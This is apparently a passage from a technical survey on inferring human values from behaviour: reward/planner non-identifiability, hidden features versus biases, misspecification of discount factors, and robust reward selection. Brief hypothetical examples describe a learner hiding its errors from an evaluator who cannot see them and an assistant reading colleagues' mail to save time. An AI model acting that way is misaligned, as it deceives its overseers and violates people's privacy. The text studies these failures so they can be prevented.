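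Extra features also have a drawback. A covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so the learner may need more varied ratings. Lang and Forré propose building the covering model from the internal representations of a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data), though they call the proposal preliminary. As support, they cite sparse autoencoders, which they interpret as linear translations from a network's representation into human concepts. That interpretation requires accurate linear readouts, which can require far more neurons than sparse recovery does. The network would also have to represent the evaluator's false beliefs, not just what is true.

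### Values, biases and simplicity

All these methods assume that the learner knows how a person turns values and beliefs into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) examine what the learner can infer without this knowledge. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The learner knows the person's policy exactly and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

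Without assumptions about the planner, every reward fits the observed policy, because some planner would produce that policy from it. The table gives four explanations for why the tenant always takes the compromise flat, and what a helper who believed each one would choose for her.

| Reward | Planner | The helper's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (0.6, 0.8) | picks the best flat | compromise, worth 10.08 |
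| Weights (−0.6, −0.8) | picks the worst flat | quiet, worth 5.4 |
| Zero for every flat | picks the compromise flat whatever the reward | any flat |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 otherwise | picks the action with the highest immediate reward | compromise |

In the maximum-entropy model, the tenant's choices depend only on the product of beta and w, so reversing both signs changes no predictions. The earlier estimates had the right sign only because the learner assumed beta was not negative. Observing her in more environments does not determine the sign, because the reversed pair predicts the same choices in all of them.

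A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and argue as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour. A short extra program applies the planner to the reward and outputs the policy.
2. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that always outputs this policy, together with a reward of zero. Degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
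3. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back also takes only a few instructions. So for any pair, including the true one, there is an equally good explanation of similar complexity with the opposite values.

These steps assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true pair has a very short description. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without proving it, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Anchoring, for example, lets an irrelevant number influence what people will pay, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a description of someone's errors contains information that her behaviour does not. Even if this part of the argument failed,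 the pair with the opposite values would still be a problem.

Mindermann and Armstrong largely accept the objection that nobody tries to infer values from behaviour and simplicity alone. People often reach similar judgements about one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share further assumptions, which the paper calls normative assumptions. The paper's result means that a learner must get such assumptions from somewhere other than observed behaviour. For instance, assuming that people usually try to get what they want is enough to exclude the reversed pair.

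### A hidden feature or a mistake

Even with that assumption, a learner may misclassify a hidden value as an error. Suppose it observes only the quietness of flats and is given the tenant's weight on quietness, 0.6, from another source. With beta = 1, it predicts log odds of 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 for the quiet flat over the central one. The observed log odds are −1.8, so something has shifted them by 7.2 towards the central flat.

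A weight of 0.8 on nearness to work explains the shift exactly, since the flats differ by 9 in discounted nearness. But the tenant could instead care only about quietness and misjudge it, perhaps because she views flats at midday, when both streets are silent. A bias that reduces the effective weight on quietness by 0.8 produces the same log odds. The quiet flat is worth 5.4 to her under either explanation. The central flat is worth 7.2 if the cause is nearness, in which case a helper should leave her choice alone, but it is worth nothing if the cause is the bias, and then the helper should suggest the quiet flat.

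More varied choices could rule out this particular bias. If quiet flats near work were available, her choices would show that the shift follows nearness rather than quietness. But a learner with an unrestricted planner could then attribute the shift to an irrational attraction to nearby flats. Her choices can establish that nearness affects her decisions, but deciding whether she values it or is making a mistake requires a normative assumption, such as Benac and colleagues' assumption that clinicians act near-optimally.

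A person's behavior may also be explained by mistaken beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew this may infer that she wanted a walk. They also model Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives immediate effort extra weight and can make people procrastinate, never does. If the feature list is incomplete, Alice might also have delayed for a reason it omits, such as caring for a sick child.

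### How much error a model of behaviour tolerates

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls an assumed model robust to a given error if every reward the learner could infer is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, or if they rank all policies in the same order.

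A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any error in that assumption, whether the goal is to recover the right optimal policies or the right ranking of all policies. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(beta Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. A learner with this model recovers the right optimal policies if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. It therefore still recovers them when the demonstrator acts optimally except for a random action one time in twenty. But it recovers the right ranking of all policies only if its only error is in the value of beta. The same is true of the maximum-entropy model.

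None of these models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small. Potential shaping explains the problem with discounting. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of gamma' while the true one is gamma. It treats the addition of gamma' Phi(s') − Phi(s) to the reward as invisible, but under the true discount factor the additions sum to

−Phi(s_0) + (gamma' − gamma)(Phi(s_1) + gamma Phi(s_2) + gamma² Phi(s_3) + …).

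If gamma' is 0.91, gamma is 0.9 and Phi is 1,000 in some state, each visit to that state after the start changes the return by 10 before discounting. Since Phi can be arbitrarily large, a tiny error in the discount factor can change which policy is best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a stronger result, using a distance between rewards that ranges from 0 to 1. However small the error in the discount factor, no bound below 0.5 holds for the distance between the inferred and the true reward, and a distance of 0.5 means the two rewards are nearly unrelated.

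This is a worst case, and a short feature list can make the damage much smaller. If the learner assumes the tenant's discount factor is 0.8 when it is really 0.9, it multiplies both her weights by 9/4 and still ranks all policies correctly. The error matters more when rewards arrive at different times. Suppose a demonstrator is indifferent between a prize one step away and another eight steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the distant prize is worth 2.1 times as much as the near one, but a learner that assumes 0.8 infers that it is worth 4.8 times as much. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that restrictions on the true reward do not change the general results much, so a designer would have to check each feature list separately. People may also not discount exponentially at all, since much research suggests that they discount hyperbolically.

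Another theorem states that arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the proof relies on demonstrators who are almost indifferent to everything, so those with opposite preferences behave almost identically.

These theorems do not cover hidden features directly. They assume that the learner can consider every possible reward and that its model can explain the behaviour it observes. A learner with an incomplete feature list can violate both assumptions.

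### Teaching the learner new features

The most direct remedy for an incomplete list is to ask people for the missing features. Bobu and colleagues (2022) have a robot learn features from human input about the features themselves, instead of from demonstrations of a whole task. For example, the manager could show her assistant a series of plans that intrude more and more on her colleagues' privacy. She would not need to know her own weights, unlike the teacher in Haug and colleagues' algorithm.

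The learned feature doesn't have to be perfect. If its hidden part points 20 degrees away from the hidden part of w, adding it still lowers the teaching risk by about two thirds. The learner then has to infer the weights from further demonstrations or comparisons in which the new feature varies.

A person can teach the learner a missing feature only if the learner's raw data contain the information that feature depends on. For example, a robot's camera may record a hot stove even if the robot has no feature for burns, and a person can then teach it one. The person must also notice that the feature is missing. An evaluator who overlooks vulnerabilities cannot teach the learner to recognise them, and people may not think of a feature that has never varied in their own choices, such as access to other people's mail.

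### Learning people's biases

Shah and colleagues (2019) try to learn how people plan instead of assuming it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that they learn the model of behaviour and the reward in two separate steps, and that they found significant practical difficulties. The same paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which more accurate models of behaviour reduced the error in the inferred reward, so learning the model of behaviour can be worthwhile.

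But a flexible planner can make an incomplete feature list more dangerous. In the tenant example, a learner that sees only quietness could fit her choices perfectly by inferring that she is biased against quiet flats. It would then correct this supposed mistake and choose the quiet flat for her. With a rigid model of behaviour, a bad fit across different sets of flats could reveal that something was wrong, but this check becomes weaker as the planner is allowed to vary more freely.

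Tasks in which the learner knows the person's reward can help to separate errors in her planning or beliefs from the effects of hidden features. If the known reward is complete, any departure from the best policy in these tasks must come from such errors. In other tasks, a departure that the same kinds of error do not explain suggests a hidden feature. This method works only if her biases are similar across tasks and someone can write down a complete reward for at least some of them.

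### Choosing among the rewards that remain

When the data leave several rewards possible, a learner can also choose one that works acceptably whichever of them is true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) study this robust approach. The simplest criterion compares policies by their worst result over all the remaining rewards.

This criterion protects the manager's colleagues if the assistant has a feature for privacy but its weight is undetermined. One of the remaining rewards has a weight of 0.8 on privacy, and under it reading everyone's mail loses 1.8. Carrying on as the manager did loses nothing under any of the remaining rewards, so the assistant leaves the mail alone. The criterion also helps with the partly sighted evaluator. Open attempts have the same value under every reward that her comparisons leave possible, but the value of hiding errors can be much lower, so the learner leaves errors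 visible.

The criterion fails if the assistant has no feature for privacy. Every remaining reward is then a weight on time, and reading the mail is an improvement whenever that weight is positive. The worst case covers only the rewards the learner can express, which may not include the person's actual values. A robust choice therefore protects against undetermined weights on visible features, but not against features in the kernel.

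It also needs a limited set of rewards to choose from. If the learner makes no assumptions about planning, the set contains every reward and its opposite. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem for this situation that, whatever policy an agent follows, some reward makes that policy's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

A learner can get some protection against hidden features by recording states and actions in more detail than its features describe, because it can then limit how far its policy departs from what people did. Suppose the true reward depends only on the recorded states and actions and lies between −1 and 1. If the discounted frequencies of all state-action pairs change by a total of x, the policy's value cannot fall by more than x, whichever features the learner has missed. Reading other people's mail would count as a departure, since the manager never did it. But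 every new way of saving time would also count, so the tighter the limit, the less the assistant can improve on what she already does.
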